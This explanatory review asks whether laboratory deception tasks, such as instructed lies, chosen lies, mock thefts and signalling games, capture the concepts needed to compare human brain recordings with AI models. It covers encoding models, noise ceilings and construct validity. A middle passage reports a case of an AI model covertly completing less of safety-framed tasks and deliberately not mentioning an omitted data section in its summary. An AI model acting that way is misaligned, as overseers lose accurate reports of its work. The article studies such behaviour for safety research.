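# Do laboratory tasks for deception, goals and values capture the right concepts for comparing brains with AI models?

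## What does it mean to match an AI model to a human brain, and when does a match count as validation?

In a brain-model comparison, a person and an AI model receive the same material, such as a story, a film or a set of pictures. A statistical test then measures how well the model's internal activity predicts the person's recorded brain activity, or how similarly the two are organised. The model's internal activity is the set of numbers its layers compute between input and output. The result counts as a match if the score is reliably higher than the scores of control comparisons, such as those using an untrained model or shuffled recordings.

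Most of this work concerns vision and language. Some researchers now want to extend it to concepts that matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They hope that a match on lying, for example, would show that a model represents deception as people do, so that developers could find the representation and monitor it. So far, the human data for such comparisons come from simplified laboratory tasks in which participants lie on instruction, play short games for small rewards, or judge hypothetical dilemmas about runaway trolleys.

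### What the recordings contain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the most common source of brain data for these comparisons, measures neural activity indirectly, through the changes in blood oxygen that follow when neurons in an area become active. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes usually a few millimetres on a side, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. *Encoding and decoding V1 fMRI responses to natural images* (2011) reports that a typical experiment measures 30,000 to 60,000 voxels every one to two seconds. In *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) give a figure closer to 100,000 voxels for a common type of scanner.

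*Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019) reports that the blood response measured by fMRI peaks about six seconds after the stimulus. Statistics can mostly correct for this lag when a participant listens to a story, but the lag is harder to correct for when someone lies. A person may weigh whether to lie, hold back the true answer, say the false one and watch for the reaction within those six seconds, and fMRI blurs these stages together unless the task spaces them out.

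Electroencephalography (EEG) has the opposite strengths. Electrodes on the scalp pick up voltage changes within milliseconds, but the skull blurs the signal, so researchers can locate its source only to within centimetres and learn little about deep structures. Electrodes inside the brain are precise in both timing and location, and can record the firing of single neurons. But they require surgery, and surgeons choose the sites for medical reasons, so researchers studying deception can record only from the areas that treatment requires. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, reports that laboratories now collect single-neuron recordings from epilepsy patients with Neuropixels, thin probes with hundreds of recording sites.

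### From a recording to a score

Researchers usually make the comparison with an encoding model, a regression (nearly always linear) that predicts brain activity from an AI model's internal activity. Suppose a participant listens to an hour of stories while a scanner takes an image every two seconds, giving 1,800 measurements per voxel. The researcher runs the same stories through a language model, saves the activity of one layer (say 4,000 numbers per word) and averages it over each two-second window. Because the blood response is slow, Dupré la Tour and colleagues copy these averages at several delays, so that the regression predicts a voxel's response at second 30 from the averages at seconds 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30. Each voxel gets its own weights because the lag varies across the brain.

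In this example the researcher now has 20,000 predictors and only 1,800 measurements. Ordinary regression could fit such data perfectly and still fail on anything new. Ridge regression reduces the danger with a penalty on large weights. It selects the weights W that minimise

‖Y − XW‖² + α‖W‖²

where Y holds the recorded responses, X holds the model's features, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term measures the error of the fit and the second the size of the weights. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), a study of brain alignment and sycophancy in models that process both images and text, follows a typical recipe. The researchers set aside a fifth of the data for the final test. On the remainder they tried six values of α between 0.1 and 10,000, using five-fold cross-validation: they fitted the regression on four-fifths, checked it on the last fifth, rotated, and kept the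 value that predicted best.

The researcher then uses the fitted weights to predict brain responses to the held-out material from the model's activity, and correlates these predictions with the recorded responses. This correlation is the brain score. A score of 1 means that the predicted and recorded responses have a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3*, the researchers averaged the correlations over the voxels of a brain region and then over participants, giving one score per model per region.

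Matches between AI models and brains are modest even in the visual cortex, which is one of the easier regions to model. In *Scaling up ridge regression for brain encoding* (2024), six participants watched the television series *Friends*, and features from an image-recognition network predicted activity in the visual cortex with correlations of up to 0.5, which corresponds to at most a quarter of the variance. Deception and long-term planning depend heavily on regions outside the sensory and motor areas. Mineault and colleagues note that computation there remains difficult to understand, partly for lack of good artificial models of tasks such as reasoning.

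Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Some groups report a correlation and others report the proportion of variance explained, which is at most 0.09 when the correlation is 0.3. Their other design choices differ too, and *LITcoder* (2025), which presents a software library meant to standardise the procedure, identifies this variety as an obstacle to replication.

A more serious difficulty is that features can predict activity in a brain area that doesn't encode them. Dupré la Tour and colleagues showed participants short silent film clips and described each clip with labels from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of concepts, such as "dog", "talking" and "building". These semantic labels predicted activity in areas that distinguish categories of object, but they also predicted activity in early visual areas, which respond to edges and motion. This happened because certain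 kinds of things in films tend to appear with certain kinds of motion, so the regression could use the labels as a proxy for motion. When the researchers added a second set of features that described motion directly and fitted both sets together, the semantic labels predicted only the category areas, and the motion features predicted only the early visual and motion areas.

The repair worked because someone had thought of motion and could measure it. That is easy enough with a film clip, but more things might accompany a lie, and researchers would have to guess most of them.

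Whole models can be just as hard to tell apart. Mineault and colleagues cite a study of English speakers listening to podcasts, in which a model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted brain responses equally well. They also plotted brain scores for vision on nine datasets, and the scores had stayed flat for six years while the models submitted kept changing. They suspect that the models are too similar, the scores are too noisy, or the tests aren't sensitive enough to distinguish one good model from another.

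### Comparing arrangements

Representational similarity analysis instead tests whether two systems arrange the same items in the same way, without mapping one system's units to the other's. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in a survey of methods that AI interpretability could borrow from neuroscience, describe it as measuring the correlation between neural responses to a set of inputs.

For example, a researcher could record the brain's pattern of activity for each of three statements: a lie, an honest mistake and a truth. The researcher then computes how dissimilar each pair of patterns is, often as one minus their correlation, which gives a list of three numbers. The same calculation on a model's activity gives a second list. The numbers below are invented.

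| Pair | Dissimilarity in the brain | Dissimilarity in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lie and mistake | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Lie and truth | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Mistake and truth | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns. Here the correlation is about 0.97, and the pairs fall in the same order in both columns. With only three pairs, the orders would match by chance one time in six, so real studies use many more items. A hundred statements give 4,950 pairs.

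Even if the agreement held up with a hundred statements, it would not show that brain and model share a concept of lying. The lie and the mistake are both false, so a system that registered only whether a statement was true, and not what the speaker intended, could produce the same columns. More statements of the same kind would not separate the two explanations. The researcher would need different items, such as a true statement chosen to mislead.

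### The noise ceiling

No model can predict everything in a brain recording, because scanners are noisy, participants move and lose focus, and the brain's response to the same sentence varies from one hearing to the next. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) notes that even a perfect model would leave some of the variation unexplained. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach on a given recording.

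Researchers estimate it by repetition. Whatever stays constant when a participant hears the same story again is signal that a model could in principle predict, and the rest is noise from the model's point of view. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) the researchers used a test story with ten repeats and calculated the highest possible correlation as

CC_max = 1 / √(1 + (1/N) × (NP/SP))

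where N is the number of repeats, NP the power of the noise and SP the power of the signal. If noise is nine times as strong as signal, a single hearing gives a ceiling of about 0.32, and the average of ten hearings raises it to about 0.73. A raw score of 0.36 against that second ceiling amounts to half of what was possible. Dividing the raw score by the ceiling in this way makes noisy and quiet brain areas comparable, though in very noisy voxels the quotient can come out above one by accident.

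All this works well for stories and pictures, but it assumes that the participant does roughly the same thing each time. A person can watch the same clip ten times, but it is much less clear that they can decide ten times to deceive the same opponent about the same card, since by the third round both players have learned something. The more strategic the behaviour, the harder it is to say what the best possible score would be. A low score could then be due to either a poor model or a poor recording.

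### Why AI safety researchers want brain data

Developers currently shape how AI models act mostly by using behavioural data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The ratings record what people chose but not how they chose it. Mineault and colleagues worry that a system can learn a shortcut that reproduces the visible behaviour but fails badly in unfamiliar conditions. They suggest that brain recordings could supply a form of process supervision, which trains a model on the steps that lead to an answer as well as on the answer.

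They see most promise where behaviour is a poor guide. People find it hard to label moral judgments or explain their social intuitions. In some cases, the aim is to measure the hidden state itself and whether it agrees with what the person does; their examples include intent, malice, duplicitousness and sycophancy. The main argument for using such measures in alignment is that a deceptive agent behaves like an honest one by design, so a measure that did not rely on its behaviour would be valuable.

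*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) makes the argument more generally. Brain activity causes the text that people write, but current models train only on the text. The training data therefore lacks functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, such as social reasoning. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) extends the idea to "reinforcement learning from human brain", in which neural signals would supplement ratings to give models a fuller picture of what people value. That paper is theoretical, and its author works for a neurotechnology company.

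According to the 2024 roadmap, nobody had yet clearly shown brain data improving a model in a way directly relevant to safety. One reason is the cost of collecting brain data. By the estimates the roadmap cites, speech conveys about 39 bits per second and other overt behaviour about 10. For reading information out of the brain, it lists rates of up to about 7 bits per second with fMRI and 13 with electrophysiological recordings of speech. EEG reached about 17 when people spelled by looking at flickering symbols, a technique the roadmap describes as less relevant to training AI models, and 1.3 when people spelled without it. Behaviour is cheaper to collect and often carries more information, so brain data is worth collecting only if it contains something that behaviour lacks.

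The other reason is subject matter. *Cognitive Dark Matter*, by Mineault and colleagues, sorted the tasks in 21 large neuroimaging datasets and found them heavily skewed towards vision and language, which AI models already handle well. Neuroscientists do study social reasoning, but mostly in small, short experiments that each test a single hypothesis. The paper proposes recordings on the order of 500 hours, partly during games such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray one another. For now, anyone comparing a model with human deception must largely rely on the small experiments.

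He et al. write about interpretability, the study of how AI models produce their outputs, and use deception as their running example. They borrow three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level concerns what deception is for and what would count as a case of it. The algorithmic level concerns how a system represents the true state of the world and the intention to mislead, and how it combines them. The implementation level concerns which circuits or brain areas carry this out. They say that most interpretability research has focused on the implementation level, and that the computational level remains comparatively neglected. They doubt that anyone has characterised deception in language models well enough to look for its mechanism.

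The same doubt applies to the human recordings, and it affects the appeal to hidden states. Researchers label scans by the task, so a scan counts as "duplicitous" because the participant was in the lying condition. If behaviour cannot reveal the hidden state, the label is only as reliable as the task is at producing that state.

### When a match counts as validation

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone compared brains with AI models. They can't measure anxiety or honesty directly, so they infer them from answers and behaviour, and they call the inferred concept a construct. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a test, and it distinguished four types of validity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the classic account of construct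 validity, the most troublesome of the four.

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the construct it is named after. No single experiment can settle it, because the construct can't be observed directly and compared with the measure. Cronbach and Meehl argued that evidence for validity builds up through successful predictions, and that predictions about very different kinds of behaviour count for more than predictions about near copies of the original test. If a brain signal appears in a task where people are instructed to lie, finding it again when people bluff at poker or conceal a debt would support it as a measure of deception much more than finding it in a second task with instructed lies.

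A measure also needs discriminant validity, the degree to which it does not respond to other things that tend to accompany the construct. The polygraph has poor discriminant validity because it registers sweating and pulse, which rise in liars but also in honest people who fear that nobody will believe them. Experimenters try to achieve discriminant validity with a control task that shares everything with the main task except the construct. In the film experiment, the motion features served the same purpose statistically.

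*The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) describes external validity as whether a result obtained with one group under one set of conditions also holds for other people, tasks and situations. A task might capture real deception among university students but reveal little about experienced negotiators.

The term "ecological validity" has changed its meaning. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined it for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the thing in the world that it indicates. For example, the size of an object's image on the retina is an uncertain cue to the object's size, and the cue's ecological validity is the correlation between the two sizes across the scenes a person encounters. Brunswik did not use the term to describe experiments. For those he had a separate idea, representative design, which held that researchers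 should sample situations from the environment of interest, just as they sample participants from a population.

Later writers conflated the two. Most psychologists now use "ecological validity" to mean the resemblance between an experiment and real life, and Holleman and colleagues object that they rarely specify which real-life setting they mean or in what respect the experiment should resemble it. Edward Thorndike made a similar complaint at the end of the nineteenth century. When Wesley Mills dismissed his experiments on cats in puzzle boxes as unnatural, Thorndike replied that Mills had not named anything concretely wrong with them. Clinical researchers call this resemblance verisimilitude, but *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments* (2024) concedes that it rests on judgement rather than an empirical indicator. Holleman and colleagues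 want researchers to stop appealing to the "real world" and specify the context they want to understand.

Ecological validity is used here in its current sense, meaning how far a task shares the features that matter with the situations researchers want to explain. For AI alignment, one can specify those features. Strategic deception means deliberately causing another party to hold a false belief because that belief serves one's aim. A long-term goal organises behaviour over many steps and survives interruption, delay and changes of method. A value is a lasting standard of what matters that guides a person's choices across different situations and requires some sacrifice. A task can lack these features whether it takes place in a scanner or on a busy street.

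Brunswik's coefficient would also be useful. For deception, it would measure how strongly a brain signal correlates with the intention to deceive across the range of situations in which people deceive. Estimating it would require more than one task in one laboratory.

A match validates a claim about deception, goals or values only if the human task evoked that construct and the match score depends on the part of the recording that reflects it. A high correlation on held-out data does not guarantee either condition, because it shows only that the model matches whatever the human task measured. So we first need to establish what people are doing when they lie, pursue rewards or judge dilemmas in these experiments.

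## Does an instructed lie resemble a lie that someone chooses to tell?

Most brain recordings of deception come from instructed lies, which are false answers that the experimenter tells participants to give. Fewer experiments study chosen lies, where participants decide for themselves whether to send a false message. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* (Meier, Ray and colleagues, 2021) pooled 45 fMRI studies and labelled each by the kind of lie it involved. At least 26 used instructed lies, and only about ten let participants choose. Comparing an AI model with the human data on deception therefore mostly means comparing it with people who are following an instruction. How much that matters depends on what deception involves and on how similar the two kinds of lie are in the brain.

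### The parts of strategic deception

Strategic deception, by definition, requires a choice to mislead and a motive for it. Someone who gets a date wrong has not made that choice, and an actor who denies a murder on stage gains nothing from being believed.

A deceiver also needs some model of the audience. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, Sip, Carmel and colleagues (2013) write that the deceiver must guess what the other person knows, how far that is from the truth, what stories that gap allows, and how likely the person is to see through them.

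People can deceive someone by telling the truth if they expect not to be believed. Players could mislead a receiver this way in a game studied in *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* (Volz, Vogeley and colleagues, 2015). Among the 29 participants analysed, these deceptive truths produced more activity than plain truths in the right temporo-parietal junction, an area that many studies link to reasoning about other people's beliefs. The overall pattern of brain activity resembled that of an ordinary lie. An experiment that sorted answers only by whether they were true would have counted these trials as honest.

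Outside the laboratory, a deceiver usually risks discovery and has to remember the story, stay consistent with it and repair it when someone asks an awkward question. Neither the risk nor the need to maintain a story is part of the definition, since an anonymous lie that nobody will ever check can still be strategic. But a model that deceived its developers would probably do so under monitoring and over many interactions, so a task without these features leaves out much of what that deception would involve.

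A recent case shows how the parts of a lie can occur separately in an AI system. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its model GPT-6 Astra. IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes the main test. Researchers made two technically identical versions of the same code, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the other. In a separate case, researchers asked it to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left that part out, and its written reasoning included a decision not to mention the omission in the summary.

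Nobody instructed Astra to do less, and the researchers could easily have thought the work was going normally. Its motive is much less clear. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding its abilities or obstructing safety research as a strategy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams, who thinks a simpler explanation is that the model considers these tasks dubious but avoids refusing openly. According to IT之家, the gap shrank from 6 percentage points to 0.75 when the researchers excluded every run whose written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt.

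The export case comes closest to strategic deception, because the written reasoning includes a decision to conceal. In the coding test, the model may have done less work without any aim that depended on what the researchers believed. The unfinished code looks the same whether or not the model meant to deceive, so a measure of deception would have to detect both the aim and the intended false belief.

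### An instructed lie, step by step

*Sex, Lies and fMRI* (Marchewka, Jednorog and colleagues, 2012) used the standard design. Twenty-nine people were scanned while they answered questions about general knowledge and about themselves, and they were told sometimes to tell the truth and sometimes to lie. In such experiments, the instruction is often just a colour on the screen.

Suppose the question is whether Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and the colour means "lie". The participant reads the question, thinks of the true answer, holds it back and presses the button for "no". The experimenters score this response as correct because the participant did as instructed. Participants in the 2012 study scored 96.5% when told to answer truthfully and 87.7% when told to lie. Lying also took longer than telling the truth (2,301 milliseconds against 2,021). It produced more activity in the insula on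 both sides of the brain, in parts of the frontal cortex, in an area that helps to prepare movements, and in several other areas.

This trial has none of the elements of strategic deception. The participant lies or tells the truth according to the colour and gains nothing from being believed. The experimenters know which answers to expect to be false, so nobody will believe the lie and the participant doesn't risk being found out. The lie ends when the participant presses the button, and the next question is unrelated. Someone who lies on cue is cooperating with the experimenters, and the accuracy score measures how well they follow the instructions.

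Marchewka and colleagues acknowledge that the design has weaknesses. They chose it to make their results comparable with those of most published studies, which had used the same design, and because polygraph examiners commonly use a similar tactic.

### Effort, memory and attention

The slower responses and extra errors suggest that lying on cue is harder than telling the truth on cue. A brain area that is more active during the lies could therefore be responding to the difficulty rather than the lie. Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues (2014) examined this and related confounds in *fMRI Lie Detection*. They first pooled 28 comparisons of lies and truths from 23 studies. Several regions appeared more often than chance would predict, including the lateral prefrontal cortex, the inferior parietal lobule and the anterior insula, though no region appeared in all or nearly all of the studies. But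 researchers also find these regions active in tasks that have nothing to do with deception, such as holding several things in memory or suppressing a habitual response.

Memory and attention can produce brain activity associated with lying even when nobody lies. Farah and colleagues describe an experiment by Hakun and colleagues in which participants picked a number between 3 and 8, then denied having picked it as numbers appeared on a screen. The lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex responded more strongly to the chosen number, and did so even when participants only watched the numbers without answering. That result came from only three people, but Gamer and colleagues found something similar with a banknote and a playing card. Participants memorised these items and later pressed a button each time they saw a picture of these or other items, so the task involved no lying. Prefrontal and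 insular areas familiar from studies of lying still responded more to the memorised items.

Such confounds can lead a test to classify honest people as liars. Kozel and colleagues took 25 people whose lies they had already detected in one mock crime and tested them on a second. Some committed the second crime and some did not, but all of them denied it. The scans correctly identified every guilty participant but misclassified 67% of the innocent ones as guilty. Farah and colleagues calculate that if 101 people took the test and one of them was lying, it would flag 68 people, 67 of them honest.

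Practice makes the problem worse because it makes lying less effortful. An early fMRI study found that memorised lies produced less activity than unpractised ones in every deception-related region except one that may help to retrieve memories. *Deception research today* (2014) describes one experiment in which participants who lied more often differed less in how quickly they lied and told the truth, and another in which a short training session made lies and truths indistinguishable by response time.

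Frequent liars pose the same difficulty. *Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions* (2018) used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the skull to track blood oxygen in the outer layers of the brain. In 32 participants, activity in regions associated with inhibition distinguished infrequent liars but not frequent ones, so a detector that relies on signs of mental effort would tend to miss the most practised liars.

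### How far the tasks fall short

A 2021 meta-analysis sorted fMRI deception tasks into six types and assessed whether participants formed an intention to lie instead of following orders, whether they interacted with anyone, and whether they had a reason to deceive. The tasks most often lacked an intention to lie, followed by social interaction. When participants had a motive, it was usually money.

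The researchers then looked for differences in brain activity across 59 contrasts, each of which subtracts the activity in one condition from that in another. Intention to lie was associated with activity in the left lateral occipital cortex, towards the back of the brain. Lying under instruction was associated with activity in the left angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe, and the right inferior frontal gyrus, which many studies link to holding back a response. The right inferior frontal gyrus also seemed to contribute to the social side of lying, in both real and simulated interactions. Monetary reward had no detectable effect. The tasks with the highest ecological validity activated only the right insula and the anterior cingulate cortex on both sides, fewer areas than the other tasks.

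These differences suggest that results from instructed lies do not simply carry over to chosen ones, but the differences are hard to interpret. Those in the occipital cortex, which mainly processes vision, may arise because free-choice tasks often differ from instructed ones in what participants see. The shorter list of areas for lifelike tasks might mean that natural lying is simpler for the brain, but it might equally reflect the small number of such tasks, since a meta-analysis with fewer contrasts has less power to detect effects.

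Researchers also disagree about which lies count as chosen. Zhen and Yu, in *Spontaneous dishonesty does not specifically engage the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex* (2022), corrected another meta-analysis, which had linked chosen lies to a region near the front of the brain's midline. They moved three experiments from the instructed group to the chosen group. In two of these, the experimenters told participants to feign memory or hearing loss but let them decide which answers to falsify, so either label is defensible. Meier and colleagues count both experiments as instructed.

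Zhen and Yu also replaced the number of people recruited with the number analysed, removed unsuitable contrasts and added studies that the original had missed. Their corrected analysis covered 19 contrasts and 354 people. The midline region no longer appeared, leaving only an area in the right inferior parietal lobe. They question whether fMRI can reliably distinguish chosen lies from chosen truths. They point out that a person who resists the temptation to lie may be making just as deliberate a decision as a person who gives in. If so, subtracting brain activity during truths from activity during lies removes the activity related to choosing, because both involve a choice.

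### Both kinds of lie in one experiment

A meta-analysis compares different people doing different tasks, so having the same people tell both kinds of lie is more informative. Yin, Reuter and Weber (2016) did this in *Let the man choose what to do*, where 44 participants played a gambling game based on Sic Bo, a dice game. Players predicted the outcome of a throw, and after a wrong prediction they could report it honestly or lie. Some of their answers were instructed and others were chosen.

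The whole-brain results that Meier and colleagues took from the study compare brain activity during chosen lies and truths with activity while looking at a fixation mark. This comparison also picks up activity from reading, betting and pressing buttons, so it can't locate a difference between chosen and instructed lies. Zhen and Yu left the study out of their analysis because it had no whole-brain results for the contrasts they needed.

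*Neural correlates of spontaneous deception in a non-competitive interpersonal scenario* (2021) compared chosen and instructed lies in a poker experiment. Players decided whether to send true or false information to other participants, and in another session they sent it on instruction. fNIRS showed more activity during chosen lies than during instructed lies in the frontopolar area (just behind the forehead), the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the frontal eye fields.

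However, chosen truths also produced more activity than instructed truths in two of those areas, the frontopolar area and the frontal eye fields. Much of the difference between chosen and instructed lies may therefore come from choosing, which honest players also do. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the difference between chosen and instructed responses was significant only for lies. This area may therefore be involved in something specific to chosen deception, but a significant result for lies and none for truths does not establish that lies and truths differ there. fNIRS also cannot measure activity in the deeper areas that appeared in the meta-analysis of lifelike tasks, such as the anterior cingulate cortex.

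Anyone who hopes to reuse the existing recordings needs to know whether a brain pattern learned from instructed lies can identify chosen ones. Feng, Hung and Hsieh (2022) tested this in *Detecting spontaneous deception in the brain* using a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns of activity into categories. They recruited 25 people and analysed data from 21.

The first task used instructed lies and included a control for effort. Participants saw a coloured triangle or square, then answered a statement about it truthfully or falsely, as instructed. On easy trials the statement was a single word, such as "red" or "triangle". To make some truthful answers as hard as the lies, Feng and colleagues used indirect statements, such as "+1 edge = square", which is true of a triangle. Participants were correct on 95% of the easy truths, 88% of the hard truths and 85% of the lies. The difference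 between the hard truths and the lies was not statistically significant, though a study of 21 people could have missed a modest difference.

In the second task, the statement was always that the figure had appeared in the first task. Participants could choose whether to lie or tell the truth. The experimenters told them that a computer would check at random for lies, and that the goal was to deceive it without getting caught.

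Feng and colleagues trained the classifier to distinguish instructed lies from hard truths, using three brain regions that stood out in the first task after they subtracted the effect of difficulty. They then tested it on the free choices in the second task, where chance accuracy was 50%. In one test, they trained and tested the classifier on data from the same person. In the other, they trained it on 20 people and tested it on the remaining one.

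| Region | Same person | New person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right angular gyrus | 54% | 58% |
| Right inferior frontal gyrus | 56% | 56% (not significant) |
| Left postcentral gyrus | 52% (not significant) | 46% (not significant) |

The decoding barely carried over from instructed to chosen lies. The classifier's best accuracy was 58%, where chance would give 50%. Earlier work had reported accuracies of 78% and 88% for single answers within one instructed task. But Farah and colleagues note that participants in that data set used one kind of button press much more often than the other, so the classifiers may have detected the rarer movement. Feng and colleagues expected lower accuracy in their own study because they trained and tested on different tasks.

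It is also unclear what the classifier detected in both tasks. In each, a lie contradicts something the participant has seen, so a classifier that detected only this contradiction would work in both. The chosen lies had little in common with strategic deception except that participants chose them. Participants received a flat $25 for the session, their opponent was a computer program, and the experimenters had told them to try to deceive it. Feng and colleagues matched the difficulty of lies and truths only in the first task, so effort could still have contributed to the differences between lies and truths in the second.

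### When someone might find out

Two experiments changed the consequences of a lie while keeping the rest of the task the same. *Reputation risk during dishonest social decision-making modulates anterior insular and cingulate cortex* (Dupont, Santangelo and colleagues, 2023) used a card game. Participants watched an opponent pick one of two face-down cards, which determined who won money. The opponent was a computer, but participants believed it was a person. Only the participant saw the card, and could report the result truthfully or reverse it. The participant's decision stayed private on some trials, but on others the opponent might find out, which put the participant's reputation at risk.

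Participants told fewer self-serving lies when their reputation was at risk. In the 22 people in the first brain analysis, chosen lies produced more activity than chosen truths in the anterior cingulate cortex, the anterior insula on both sides and several other regions. Part of the left insula responded more to lies specifically when reputation was at risk. The anterior cingulate cortex showed the same dependence on risk in a narrower analysis, which compared self-serving lies with truths that cost the participant money and had usable data from 15 people.

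The effect also varied between people. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about manipulativeness told more self-serving lies under risk and showed less activity in the left anterior cingulate cortex while telling them.

These samples are small. Lies under risk were also rarer, so some of the additional activity might reflect making an infrequent response. Dupont and colleagues searched only within regions that had responded differently to chosen and instructed trials, so their maps can't show what the two kinds of lie have in common.

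The other experiment, by Sip and colleagues, varied whether people thought a machine could detect their lies. Each participant searched two rooms, "stole" either a pair of earphones or a memory stick, and hid it in a locker. In the scanner, they answered questions while wired to a fake lie detector. The experimenters had introduced the interrogator as an expert, and participants heard when the detector was supposedly on or off. Participants could keep the object if the interrogator could not tell whether they had taken anything.

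The experimenters never explicitly told participants to lie, but they gave them little opportunity to be honest. They had asked participants to commit the theft, and they excluded one person who confessed within the first few questions. They also excluded someone who fell asleep, which left 17 people for the analysis.

False answers produced more activity than true answers in the right amygdala, the right inferior frontal gyrus and the left posterior cingulate cortex. Memory could explain this difference, because the false answers were about the object that the participant had taken and the true answers were about the one left behind. Activity in the left temporal pole and around the right hippocampus also increased during lies, but only when participants thought the lie detector was on. Memory explains this effect less well, because the object was the same whether they thought the detector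 was on or off.

General nervousness about the detector is also an unlikely explanation, because *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow* reports no brain region that responded to it regardless of the answer. However, the researchers did not correct their threshold for the number of voxels tested, so the exact locations are uncertain.

The participants' accounts show what the instructed task leaves out. Twelve of the 17 said lying was easier with the detector off. Eight had tried to avoid detection, for instance by controlling their breathing. One described delaying truthful answers about the other object to confuse the interrogator. That participant was thinking about what the interrogator would infer and using true answers to mislead.

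The tasks include the parts of strategic deception to very different degrees:

| Task | Choice | Motive | Audience | Risk of discovery | Upkeep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with an instruction to lie | No | None | None | None | None |
| Figures with a free choice to lie | Yes | A goal set by the experimenter | Computer | Random detection | None |
| Card game | Yes | Money | Computer posing as a person | Opponent may learn of the lie | None |
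| Mock theft | Limited | Keeping the object | Interrogator | Fake lie detector | Denials during one interrogation |

Even in the mock theft, participants had to maintain their story only during the scan. None of the four tasks resembles a deception that someone keeps up for weeks while other people gather evidence against it.

### What instructed lies can isolate

Researchers who use instructed lies have a reasonable defence. *Cortical oscillations and event-related brain potentials during the preparation and execution of deceptive behavior* (2024) concedes that the design excludes motives and feelings, such as those involved in willingly lying to achieve a goal. But it argues that the design keeps, and even isolates, the key cognitive components of lying.

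An instructed lie requires a person to hold back the truth and give a different answer, as a chosen lie often does. Instructing people to lie also lets researchers know exactly when each lie occurs and collect as many lies as truths. When people choose freely, some hardly ever lie and others lie almost every time, which leaves too few lies or too few truths to analyse.

The evidence gives this defence some support. Feng and colleagues' classifier carried over to some extent between instructed and chosen lies, which it could not have done if the two had nothing in common in the brain. The poker results are also compatible with the idea that a chosen lie is an instructed lie with a decision added.

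The defence is weaker where it claims that the isolated component is central to deception. Holding back the truth takes effort when telling it is the habitual response, but telling the truth isn't always habitual. Farah and colleagues suggest that telling an abhorrent truth may take more effort than repeating a well-rehearsed lie. They also describe an experiment in which participants could gain money by cheating. Those who tended to cheat showed more activity in control-related regions whether they behaved honestly or dishonestly, while those who tended to be honest did not. Dupont and colleagues cite evidence that cognitive control can help cheaters to be honest and honest people to cheat. The effort of suppression therefore seems to depend on what a person would otherwise do, so it can accompany honesty as well as deception.

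Researchers who isolate a component also assume that it works in much the same way once the missing parts are restored. The studies of reputation and detectability count against this. In both, the difference between lies and truths changed with what participants believed other people might discover, even though the false answer was the same. A researcher who had recorded only instructed lies could not have predicted those changes.

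Instructed lies are useful for studying how people suppress one answer and give another, but a task could require the same thing without calling it a lie. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2015) included such a condition in *Decoding the processing of lying using functional connectivity MRI*. Their 32 participants answered questions truthfully, deceitfully or inversely, where an inverse answer reverses the true one. Comparing the deceitful answers with the inverse answers, as well as with the truthful ones, would show whether suppression explains all of the brain signal. Without such a control, a brain signal from instructed lies is better evidence of suppression than of deception.

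Studies of chosen lies need a control too. In most of these games, lying is also the selfish option, so a brain signal could track selfishness instead of deception. Researchers tested this possibility with a signalling game in 2024.

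## Can a brain signal of deception be told apart from self-interest?

*Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (Lee, Niu and colleagues, 2024) used two games with identical payoffs to separate lying from selfishness. Players could lie in only one of them.

### Two games with the same payoffs

In both games, the participant in the scanner was a sender who saw two ways of dividing money with a receiver. For example, option A might give the sender $10 and the receiver $7, while option B gave the sender $7 and the receiver $10. The receiver saw only the sender's message, not the amounts, and then chose an option.

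In the deception game, the sender could claim that either option A or option B would earn the receiver more money. One claim was true, and the other was false but favoured the sender. In the control game, the sender could only state a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A". Asking for the $10 was as selfish as lying to get it, but the request made no false claim about the receiver's earnings.

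Each game had 46 rounds, and in 40 of them the better option for the sender was the worse one for the receiver. Lee and colleagues included the other six, in which one option was better for both, to check that participants were paying attention. Senders knew each round had a new receiver who would never learn whether the message was true. Senders got no feedback, but the experimenters told them that receivers followed the message 78% of the time. At the end, the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen round from each game.

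Lee and colleagues excluded seven of their 40 participants who made the same kind of choice in more than 90% of rounds in at least one game, because a predictor needs examples of both choices. The results from the remaining 33 therefore describe people who sometimes lied and sometimes didn't, and leave out the most consistent liars.

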